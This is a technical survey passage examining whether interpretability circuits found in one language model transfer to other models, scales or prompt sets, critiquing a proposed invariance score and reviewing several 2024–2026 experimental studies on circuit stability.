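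Researchers cannot experiment on or observe a target network that has not been trained yet, so they can predict only effects that transfer directly or that depend on something known in advance, such as the mix of prompts the network will receive. If the network will be trained from scratch, the prediction depends entirely on assuming that certain roles will appear and work as they do in the source.

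Researchers need to assume less when fine-tuning is planned in advance. If a developer commits to freezing layers 6 to 11 and everything after them, researchers know before training begins that those parts will need no S-nodes. They can measure how the late layers respond to different boundary states before fine-tuning, and the results will still hold afterward. However, they cannot know in advance which boundary states the fine-tuned early layers will produce.

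## Proposed transportability tests for circuits

The most explicit plan for applying selection diagrams to circuits is Mechanistic Validity's *A12 — Transportability (Pearl & Bareinboim)*, an entry on a website about evaluating claims about circuits. The site lists no author or institution. The entry covers the formal conditions under which a circuit found in one network also holds in another network, at another scale or on other data. Its main example is whether the name movers of GPT-2 Small carry over to GPT-2 Medium.

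The entry describes two instruments, which are programs to run on a pair of networks. Cross-model invariance compares the wiring of two circuits and returns a score. Transportability analysis would build a selection diagram and apply do-calculus to it, but in May 2026 it was listed as "a stub awaiting implementation". Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* reports initial comparisons with Gemma-2B and Qwen-0.5B, two small language networks, but no completed ablation or interchange test across networks yet.

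### The invariance score

The score for two circuits C₁ and C₂ is

```
invariance = 1 − SHD(C₁, C₂) / (|C₁| + |C₂|)
```

where |C| is the number of edges in a circuit. SHD, the structural Hamming distance, is the number of edges that someone would have to add or delete to turn one circuit into the other.

Suppose one circuit has 30 edges, the other has 40, and they share 21. Then 9 edges occur only in the smaller circuit and 19 only in the larger, so the distance is 28 and the score is 1 − 28/70 = 0.60. The same number comes from doubling the shared edges and dividing by the total, 2 × 21/70, because the total counts each shared edge twice and the distance removes everything else. So the score is a plain measure of overlap between two lists of edges, which statisticians call the Dice coefficient. (Some versions of the distance count a reversed arrow as one change instead of two. X → Y and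 Y → X would then score 0.5, although they share no edge.)

A difference in size between two circuits limits their score. If a circuit of 30 edges lies entirely inside one of 50, they score 60/80 = 0.75. To score above 0.8, the smaller circuit needs more than two thirds as many edges as the larger. GPT-2 Medium has more than twice as many heads as GPT-2 Small, so its circuit could be larger just because it spreads the same computation across more heads.

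Researchers have to match the components of the two networks before they can count shared edges. Matching heads by number would give GPT-2 Small and its shuffled copy a score close to zero. The entry requires the same "component roles" in both networks but doesn't explain how to find them. Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, which uses the same script, matches heads by role and relative depth. For example, it looks for name movers 60% to 80% of the way through the layers. Even in GPT-2 Small, that range would miss name mover 10.0, which is at 10/12, or 83%. This is a drawback of matching by position, which Trott treats as optional.

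The matching also determines how detailed the comparison is. Merging heads into roles removes edges that might have differed, so coarser roles tend to give higher scores. Merging everything into a single role gives both networks the same diagram, Prompt → Circuit → Output, and therefore a perfect score.

### Equal wiring and unequal effects

Methods for finding circuits usually keep an edge if its measured effect is large enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and cutting the edge from the name movers to the output lowers the logit difference by 3.0 in one network and 0.3 in the other. Both circuits contain the edge, so it counts as agreement despite the tenfold difference. Another edge, with effects of 0.11 and 0.09, counts as disagreement. The entry describes the test as comparing interchange intervention accuracy as well as edges, but the formula uses only the edges.

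Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* adapts a set of requirements from measurement theory, which uses them to check whether a test measures the same thing in two groups. The weakest requirement, and the only one the invariance score concerns, is that the structure is the same. A stronger one is that a one-unit change in the underlying quantity changes the measurement by the same amount in both groups. The strongest is that the same level of the quantity also gives the same measurement. The two invented networks whose activations averaged 0 and 5 meet the first two requirements but fail the third, which is why zero ablation affected them so differently.

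A perfect invariance score is evidence that two networks share the arrows of a causal diagram, which a selection diagram already assumes before any S-nodes are added. Shared arrows are compatible with an S-node at every variable, and in that case experiments on the source network are of no use.

A low score does not rule out transfer either. Two networks may have very different wiring in their early layers but identical late layers. Researchers can then still transport the effect of ablating a late head, provided they can account for the difference in what reaches the late layers.

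### What supports the bands

On the site's scale, a score above 0.8 means the circuit's structure is transportable, and a score below 0.4 means the circuit is specific to one network. If some edges match well and others do not, the circuit is "partially transportable". The example's 0.60 falls between the two cutoffs. The entry gives no data or derivation for either cutoff. *D07* uses a different measure, the share of the larger network's circuit components that have a match in the smaller network's circuit, with cutoffs at 70%, 40% and 30%.

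Any fixed cutoff needs an estimate of how much overlap to expect by chance. The role-level diagram for the indirect-object task has 11 arrows among its seven roles and the output. If the order of these eight variables is fixed, 28 arrows are possible. Two diagrams that each had 11 of these arrows, chosen at random, would share 4.3 on average and score 0.39, just below the top of the lowest band.

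A lower score can still be far above chance when the comparison is between individual connections. The two networks that Kong and colleagues compared shared about 320 of their 1,000 most influential connections on the indirect-object task, a score of 0.32. If there were 300,000 possible connections, two random sets of 1,000 would share about three. The site's scale would still class the overlap of 320 as specific to one network.

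Other pages on the site set a higher standard. *Criterion E6* requires researchers to state how they matched components and what result they would expect from unrelated components. It also classes a comparison between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium as a test of robustness within one family, not of transfer between architectures. A central principle of Mechanistic Validity is that no single high score validates a claim about a circuit, which is hard to reconcile with inferring transportability from a score of 0.8.

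A second useful baseline would be the score between two circuits found in the same network. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* notes that activation-patching scores depend on the ablation method and the prompts, so repeating the search with a different method or different prompts may produce a different circuit. If two circuits from the same network scored only 0.65, a score of 0.60 between circuits from two networks would be little evidence that the networks differ.

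### The planned formal test

The plan for the transportability analysis has four steps:

1. Build a selection diagram by identifying which variables differ between the networks because of architecture, training data or scale.
2. Use do-calculus to check whether source experiments and target observations determine the quantity of interest in the target.
3. If they do, verify the result by experiment. If they do not, find the smallest set of extra experiments on the target that would settle it.
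4. Report "yes", "no" or "conditional", with the S-nodes that block or allow the transfer.

The planned command takes a task and the names of two networks, but it has no argument for the effect to transport. Transportability is a property of an effect rather than of a circuit, so a single result for the whole circuit would hide differences between its effects. For example, suppose two networks receive the same prompts and differ only in their name movers. The effect of ablating the duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition signal transfers directly, because the name movers come later, but the effect of the same ablation on the output does not.

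The command has no argument for a diagram either, so the script would have to work out the S-nodes itself. A difference in size or training data does not show which mechanisms differ between two networks, so someone still has to justify each decision to leave out an S-node.

A complete algorithm exists for checking the diagram with do-calculus, but for neural networks it can give a useless answer. If the diagram includes the prompt and every activation, the algorithm would return "yes" for any two networks that share the diagram, wherever the S-nodes were, because in theory the target's recordings identify every effect. But nobody could evaluate the resulting formula, because the prompt fixes every activation. If the investigator leaves the prompt out, many of the answers change to "no". A working script would therefore need to check for overlap, which the plan does not mention.

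Experiments on the target are a reasonable way to validate a new method, even though transport is meant to reduce the need for them. If a prediction failed, researchers would still have to find out whether the error was in the diagram, the matching of components or the estimates. When transport is impossible, the complete algorithm returns graphs that show where the obstacle is, but choosing the smallest set of extra experiments is a separate problem.

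"Conditional" is the most realistic of the three verdicts. Every positive answer assumes that the investigator was right to leave out certain S-nodes, so a report should list those omissions along with the S-nodes in the diagram.

### A rule that is stricter than the theory

The entry also offers a shortcut, in which a circuit transfers if its wiring does not rely on any variable affected by an S-node. Otherwise, researchers need further experiments on the target, which the theory can identify. The shortcut would exclude many effects that the theory allows researchers to transport. In the mediator formula, the S-node points at cholesterol, which carries part of the drug's effect, but the original trial and observations of the target are still enough to compute the target effect. The entry's own definition of transportability allows researchers to use such observations.

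When one network is compared across two sets of prompts, the shortcut would exclude everything, because the S-node points to the prompt and the prompt influences every activation. Researchers can still reweight the results by a feature of the prompts if that feature is S-admissible.

The shortcut could also be too lenient if "affected" covers only the variables that S-nodes point at directly. When the S-node points at the S-inhibition heads, a circuit of only the name movers would pass, even though the name movers would receive a different signal in the target and ablating them could have a different effect.

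The site also treats differences in head count and width as preventing transfer. That is right if the variables are individual heads, but not necessarily if they are roles.

### Saying what should transfer

Joshi and colleagues propose no score or program. Their position paper, from February 2026, is about how researchers should state a finding before anyone tries to generalise it. It relies on three terms from causal inference:

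- The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly.
- The intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to estimate that quantity.
- The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available ways of interacting with the network cannot tell apart.

They illustrate the last term with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, so anyone limited to those methods has to treat them as equivalent until a magnet is available. The two invented networks that read h and r also have to be treated as equivalent until someone intervenes on them.

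Transport depends on the estimand, the intervention and the equivalence class. The estimand is the effect that the formula must compute, and the intervention must mean the same thing in both networks. The equivalence class matters because explanations that agree in the source may disagree in the target. Suppose every source prompt mentions the indirect object first, as the sentence about Mary and John does. "This head copies the name that occurs once" and "this head copies the first name" then fit the results equally well. If half the target prompts reverse the order of the names, the two explanations predict different outputs on those prompts. More source prompts with the original order would not show which explanation is right.

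### Predicting which prompts an edit reaches

Model editing changes a network's weights so that it gives a different answer to some question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Edits can stop working when someone rephrases the question. Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to unexamined transportability assumptions. They suggest that researchers might use transportability theory to predict, before an edit, which prompts it should affect, and might design editing methods to produce effects that transfer rather than success on the test prompts. They present both ideas as research questions, give no selection diagram or experiment for either, and leave testing such predictions to future work.

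The reweighting formula suggests a way to predict the success rate of one kind of edit. Suppose the edit changes an MLP in the middle of the network and works mainly when the earlier layers produce a signal identifying the subject of the question. The edit does not change those earlier layers, so researchers can measure how often the signal occurs on new prompts before making the edit. Suppose similar edits in the past worked on 90% of prompts with the signal and 5% of prompts without it. If the signal occurs on 40% of the rephrased questions, the predicted success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39%.

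This prediction assumes that the signal is S-admissible, so that nothing else about the rephrased questions matters. It also assumes that the new edit will behave like the old ones.

In an appendix on transportability (B.6), Joshi and colleagues extend the question to steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. They imagine a vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on one set of prompts, and ask whether it would also work on other kinds of prompts, in other networks or in deployment. For new prompts, the selection diagram has an S-node at the prompt, and the network is unchanged. In another network, the activations may have a different length and their coordinates may have a different meaning, so researchers would have to translate the vector before they could ask whether it works there. Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability research has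 largely not adopted the tools for such questions, and the appendix does not apply them to its own example.

### The pilot study of 186 claims

The pilot study in the same paper compares the strength of researchers' wording with the strength of their methods, using the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The study assigned one rung to the method and one to the wording of each of 186 claims from 50 papers, and counted a gap if the wording was on a higher rung. For example, there was a gap of two rungs when a claim that a network "encodes" a concept was based only on a classifier that can read the concept from activations.

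Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap, or 53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The coding behind this figure is uncertain in several ways:

- A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial coding with human oversight. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 16% of those needed corrections.
- Seven language models then coded all the claims again. They found gaps in between 34% and 66% of them, and their agreement about the wording fell short of the threshold that the researchers had set in advance.
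- The coding ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".
- Treating conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as harmless lowers the rate to 47%.
- The appendix describes a data file with 57 annotated papers, although the study reports 50.

The paper also treats the word "encodes" inconsistently. Its coding rules put the word on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. By the checklist's standard, a classifier's success would support that wording, and the gap of two rungs would disappear.

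For a single prompt, interventions and counterfactuals are also harder to separate than the ladder suggests. Answering a counterfactual question requires holding fixed the outside inputs that produced the original run. In a network that computes its output without random sampling, the prompt is the only such input, so rerunning it with one activation changed gives the counterfactual answer. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation patching lacks the structural model needed for this, though they also list when interventions and counterfactuals coincide as an open question. Their caution is more warranted for claims about concepts such as honesty, because nobody knows exactly how these concepts relate to the activations.

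Joshi and colleagues themselves warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. The gap rate also doesn't measure how often findings fail to transfer. Suppose researchers ablate a head in GPT-2 Small and conclude that ablating its counterpart in GPT-2 Medium has the same effect. The method and the claim are both on the intervention rung, so the gap is zero even if the conclusion is wrong.

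### The pragmatic alternative

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much theory. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others that researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. One advantage is that this avoids relying on internal measures that can look good without showing much about the network. For example, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features, can reconstruct them accurately even if its features do not correspond to anything the network uses.

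Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the proxy. Several internal explanations may account for good results on the proxy task, and some would fail on the real one. They cite classifiers that were built on sparse autoencoder features and failed when the data changed. They therefore think the evidence has to narrow down the possible explanations.

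The proposal is right that moving from a proxy to the real goal is a transport problem. Anyone who expects the same success rate in both is assuming direct transport, even if they don't draw a diagram. But transport requires only that the data and assumptions determine the effect, and this is possible even when many circuits fit the evidence.

So a pragmatist can often correct a result without knowing the mechanism. Suppose a classifier that reads a network's activations catches 95% of short dishonest answers and 60% of long ones. If 90% of the dishonest answers in the proxy task are short, the classifier catches 91.5% overall. If only 20% are short in deployment, the expected rate is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 67%. This calculation requires length to be S-admissible, which the proxy results alone cannot establish. It also requires the proxy task to include some long dishonest answers, which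 are needed to estimate the 60% rate.

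## What experiments show about circuits in other networks and on other inputs

Several teams have measured what stays the same when the network or the prompts change. Their results bear on which S-nodes an investigator can reasonably leave out of a selection diagram, although none of the teams drew one or derived a transport formula. Some intervened on the networks, while others only compared activations, which is much weaker evidence about mechanisms.

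### When and where a head appears

Trott tracked 1-back heads through training. These heads attend from each token to the one just before it, as the previous-token heads in the indirect-object circuit do. He used Pythia networks of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size and the same training data for all. At 16 points in training, he ran each network on ten English stories and computed the average share of attention that each head gave to the preceding token.

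At every size, strong 1-back attention tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens. Trott then took each network's highest-scoring head at each point in training and compared the resulting curves. The average correlation was 0.99 between networks of the same size and 0.95 between networks of different sizes. In larger networks, scores rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and peaked higher. The strongest heads were less consistent in position. Even among the smallest networks, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

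These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same step and then level off will correlate strongly, and a correlation ignores differences in height. If attention to the preceding token were always twice as high in one network as in another, the correlation would still be 1. Trott also made no interventions, and acknowledges that he did not investigate what the heads contribute to predictions. His results support the assumption that a certain role will appear in a Pythia network that nobody has trained yet, but they do not show that later components will use it in the same way.

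In earlier work on whole circuits, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for the indirect-object task and others through the training of Pythia networks with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the result as a stable algorithm with fluctuating components. According to Sun and Toneva, Tigges and colleagues also found that larger networks needed more components to carry out the same algorithm. An investigator using role-level variables would hope for both patterns. But Makou and colleagues point out that Tigges and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the circuits affected what the circuits did.

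### Predicting a larger network's circuit

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* describes a method that uses the results of a circuit search in a small network to predict a circuit in a larger one. In the main experiment, the source was Llama-3 1B, which has 528 attention heads and MLPs, and the target was Llama-3 3B, which has 700. The search in the source scores each component by its importance to a task. A learned 528-by-700 matrix then converts these scores into predicted scores for the target's components.

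The researchers train this matrix by intervening on the target:

1. Convert each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1.
2. Run the target on a prompt and on a corrupted version that lacks the relevant information.
3. Set each component's activation to m times its value on the original prompt plus (1 − m) times its value on the corrupted one.
4. Adjust the matrix so that the output stays close to the output on the original prompt, with a penalty on the average m so that it does not simply keep every component.

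The method therefore uses experiments on the target for some tasks to predict the target's circuit for another task. It does not transfer a finding to a network that researchers have only observed. The paper's appendix acknowledges that these experiments require computation, so the method saves computation only when researchers reuse one matrix for many tasks.

A good result on the training tasks is weak evidence that the two networks correspond. Each target component has 528 weights of its own, so some matrix can turn the source scores for five tasks into almost any five target circuits. The informative test is to train the matrix on five tasks and predict the circuit for the sixth. The scores below are areas under the faithfulness curve. A random, untrained matrix scores 0.25 on every task.

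| Task left out of training | Predicted circuit | Direct search in the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Indirect objects** | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| **Multiple choice** | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| **Addition** | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| **Subtraction** | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| **Easier science questions** | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| **Harder science questions** | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| **Average** | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The prediction's average is higher only because of arithmetic, where the direct search did no better than a random matrix. On the other four tasks, the direct search averages 0.44 and the prediction 0.41. Some of the tasks left out were also similar to ones that stayed in. For example, the matrix that predicted the addition circuit had been trained on subtraction, and the one for harder science questions had been trained on the easier ones. The indirect-object task has no such close match among the other five, and the prediction scored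 only 0.31 on it.

The source scores do contribute something, because shuffling them after training lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.30. Matching components by type and relative depth, without training, scored 0.25 on every task, so position alone did not help for this pair. A more flexible mapping raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when the training and test tasks were the same, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on tasks left out of training. The extra flexibility helped fit the target's behaviour on known tasks but did not capture a correspondence that holds on others.

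Other pairs of networks gave weaker results relative to a direct search. From Llama-3 1B to 8B, the average on tasks left out of training was 0.46, about the same as before, but the direct search scored 0.73. The 3B network is closer in size to the 8B network, yet predictions from it averaged only 0.38, so the size gap doesn't fully explain the weaker results. For three pairs of Qwen-2.5 networks, the averages were between 0.29 and 0.31, compared with at least 0.82 for the direct search.

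The researchers also tested the method on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. On the indirect-object task, the predicted circuit scored 0.25, no better than random, while the direct search scored 1.42. The direct search did no better than random on the other five tasks, so they were of little use for training the matrix. But even when the matrix was trained on the indirect-object task itself, the predicted circuit scored only 0.22. Some matrix would have produced the circuit that scored 1.42, but the training did not find it. The low scores are therefore due to the method and are not evidence that the two networks use different circuits.

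### Similar activations are not causal evidence

Sun and Toneva got the low scores between GPT-2 and Pythia on the indirect-object task by comparing activations on 200 sentences, using ten variants of each network. They used interventions only to produce the variants, and did not change a role in both networks to see whether the outputs responded alike. GPT-2 and Pythia also had different training data, which could make their activations less similar whatever algorithm they use for this task. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. Two pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small, were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why.

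Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested more directly whether similar activations mean similar processing. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 networks from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They mainly used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the patterns that a set of prompts forms in two networks' activations and gives a score from 0 to 1.

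One study identified the first layer in each network at which a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the network would answer correctly. Across 91 pairs of networks, the average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Other results in the same study show why it would be a mistake to leave out the S-nodes in the early layers because of this high similarity.

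Networks with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained networks. High similarity can therefore come from the architecture and the prompts alone. Pairs of networks also had more similar activations when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Except in mathematics, similarity was higher on problems that most networks failed than on those that most solved.

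Usama and Chang then tested by ablation whether the information that networks share affects their answers. They trained a classifier to predict from one network's activations whether that network would be right. The classifier's predictions were correct 66% of the time on other networks. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers. In a second test, limited to problems that at least ten of 14 networks had solved, removing them changed 5.5%.

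They conclude that networks share information about correctness without using it much. This is a narrow result. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier had found little shared information to remove. A signal that an answer is likely to be right also may not help produce that answer. The early layers may share other information that does affect the output, such as the names in a prompt, which this experiment did not remove.

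Low similarity is no better evidence that mechanisms differ. Suppose two networks each represent the same two signals, a and b, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The first network stores them as 10a and b, and the second as a and 10b. Their CKA is only 200/10,001, or about 0.02, yet the later layers of either network could rescale the signals and compute the same output.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The two invented networks that read h and r have a similarity of 1 but respond differently to the same ablation.

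### One network, several versions of a task

Changing only the prompts does not change the network's mechanisms. But a circuit is a subset of the network that researchers chose using particular prompts, so it can fail on new prompts if the network's behavior on them depends on parts the researchers left out.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how often this happens in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The four tasks were indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence and entity binding. In entity binding, a model might be told that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then be asked what box D contains.

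They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, which changed the complexity, syntax or subject matter but kept the rule for the right answer. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others while ablating everything outside it. They then tested the circuit on a second variant of the same task. They counted it as transferring if it was about as faithful there as the second variant's own circuit, allowing for chance variation in the test prompts.

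| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indirect objects** | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| **Entity binding** | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| **Addition** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sequence completion** | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All tasks** | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Among the other tasks, every sequence-completion pair transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 indirect-object pairs did, including none of the seven in GPT-2 Small.

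Rai and colleagues suggest two explanations for transfer in only one direction. One variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two mechanisms may differ but partly overlap. Faithfulness can fall sharply when a circuit is tested on another variant. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

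An item's position is easy to record, so researchers could use it to predict a circuit's faithfulness on a new mix of prompts. If half of the target's questions concerned the first item and half the eighth, averaging the first-item circuit's faithfulness on the two kinds of question would give a prediction of 0.60. Because faithfulness is a ratio, this average is correct only if the full network beats the empty circuit by the same margin on both kinds. The prediction also requires overlap, so researchers must already have tested the circuit on questions about the eighth item.

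This study accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search for circuits. A second search, with new prompts from the same variant, might have produced a different circuit that transferred better or worse. Rai and colleagues could estimate this variation by repeating the search several times for each variant.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as each task's own circuit. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, 28% from both and 2% from neither. Finding that one circuit is faithful on two sets of prompts therefore does not prove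 that the network processes both sets in the same way.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter most for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. The groups could also help identify features to test for S-admissibility, although an effect may still vary among prompts that share a pattern of important connections.

### When different circuits do the same job

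Makou and colleagues studied the opposite possibility, that circuits may look different but work the same way. In their main task, a prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The network should respond with the target word. They changed only how common the words were in the network's training data, using four bands of word frequency and a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They used three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions and tested five Pythia networks, which gave 75 circuits.

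The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rarer words were larger. But the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands, so the structural differences are weak evidence that the networks have specialised circuits for rare and common words. The connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest network. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands and found them interchangeable.

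Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits that did the same job. Makou and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy. When several connections can carry the same information, the search keeps only some of them, and a slight change in the prompts can alter which ones.

A failure to find specialisation is convincing only if the tests could have detected it. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

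In the Pythia study, the transfer test could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the network. The study did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or inside individual components. A smaller version of the experiment, on subject-verb agreement, gave a similar result.

The way researchers test a circuit can matter more than any of these differences. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two laboratories could therefore test the same circuit on the same new prompts and disagree about whether it transfers.

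These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. Replacing common words with rare ones does not change the steps needed to copy a word, whereas adding a third person to a sentence or asking about a later item may. The second study also found that structure was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer. On Mechanistic Validity's invariance score, these medians become 0.70, 0.71 and 0.62, all in the same middle band.

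Li and Subramani (2026) give a more extreme example in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which used two search methods to extract circuits for six tasks in five networks. The circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 in their heads and MLPs, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. A score based on overlap would therefore rate two different tasks in one network as more alike than two analyses of a single task.

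Li and Subramani also tested whether a circuit matters specifically for its own task. They ablated the circuit by setting all its components to zero, an intervention they write in do-notation, and measured the fall in accuracy. With one search method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

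However, the circuits were consistent across prompts. With the first method, a median of 89% of the components that mattered for one prompt also mattered for at least half of the task's prompts. Most of this consistency came from MLPs the network uses for many tasks. An effect that carries over from one set of prompts to another may therefore come from general-purpose components. Researchers can check this by ablating an unrelated task's circuit and comparing the damage with that from ablating the task's own circuit.

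Li and Subramani got the reverse pattern when they repeated the analysis with individual neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs. Ablating a task's own neurons did much more damage than ablating another task's, but a median of only 4% of the neurons that mattered for one prompt also mattered for at least half of the other prompts. Even within a single network, the level of detail at which researchers define a circuit affects how well it seems to transfer.

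Another response to unstable circuits is to keep only the components that do not depend on a few particular prompts. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search on many random subsets of the prompts and keep a component only if almost every run selects it. If each run drops each prompt with 90% probability and a component appears in more than 95% of runs, their theorem guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that adding, removing or replacing up to five prompts would not remove it from the circuit.

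The experiments applied the method to image classifiers and GPT-2 Small. On unusual or altered images, accuracy was up to 56% higher than with ordinary circuits, and in GPT-2 Small the circuits needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. The theorem does not explain the results on unusual images, because it covers a few changes to the prompts, not a new set of prompts. It also guarantees only that a component stays in the circuit, not that ablating the component will have the same effect elsewhere.

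### Neurons that transfer for the wrong reason

Yavuz tested three small networks, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, on the two-step questions, such as the *Lion King* question about Simba and Scar. Patching the 12 selected neurons from the first-step question changed the preferred answer on 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random neurons changed it on none.

Yavuz measured each effect as a fraction of the network's original margin between the final answer and the intermediate one, so an effect above 1 reverses which of the two the network scores higher. On the question used to select the neurons, the median effect was between 1.5 and 1.9 in the three networks. On other two-step questions, the same neurons' median effect was 0.09 to 0.18.

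Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group on rephrased questions and ranked them from weakest to strongest effect. The rankings were almost the same as on the original question, with rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. This shows that the same neurons matter in both wordings, but a rank correlation does not compare the sizes of the effects. If a new wording halved every effect, the correlation would still be 1, even though many subsets would no longer change the answer.

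The subsets also show that the 12 neurons are not a unique circuit. On the *Lion King* question, as few as four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the network's original margin was below 4, and on 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

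Yavuz also inserted activations from an unrelated two-step question. These lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92% of its original size, about half as much as activations from the matching first-step question did. Some of the change from Scar to Simba therefore came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying information about Simba.

The capital-city neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, whose effect transferred because their activations were nearly constant, are a clearer warning because they passed almost every usual check. Zeroing 12 random neurons instead had almost no effect. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. One neuron had the strongest effect on all ten original questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the order of the two answer options. Only the test with activations from other capital questions raised doubts about them.

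The effect is stable, so a researcher could use it to predict what zeroing these neurons would do on another question about capitals. But every question had the same format, with two options and three worked examples, so the neurons may help the model answer in that format rather than recall capitals. Testing them on two-option questions about other subjects, and on questions about capitals in other formats, could help show which explanation is right.

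### What was held fixed and what varied

The experiments fall into two groups. In the first, the networks' weights differed:

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | Training data and test stories | Random seed, size | None | Similar timing, less consistent position |
| *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment* | Family of networks | Size, and the task left out of training | Mixing activations in the target | Partial prediction for Llama-3, little for Qwen-2.5 |
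| Sun and Toneva | Indirect-object task | Family, size | Changes outside each circuit | Activations alike within families, less so between them |
| Usama and Chang | Reasoning problems | Family, size | Removing shared directions within each network | Activations alike early and unlike late; few answers changed |

In the second, the weights were the same, so any difference came from the prompts, the task or the search for a circuit:

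| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Task | Complexity, syntax, subject matter | Ablating everything outside the circuit | 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways |
| Makou and colleagues | Structure of the task | Word frequency, repeated searches | Ablating connections, swapping activations | Different circuits did the same job |
| Li and Subramani | Network | Prompts, task, search method, level of detail | Zeroing circuits | Whole components recurred but were not specific; neurons were the reverse |
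| Anani and colleagues | Search method | Some of the prompts or images | Testing circuits on their own | Stable components, better results on unusual images |
| Yavuz | Selected neurons | Wording, question | Patching and zeroing | Order of effects held across wordings; effects were weak on other two-step questions |

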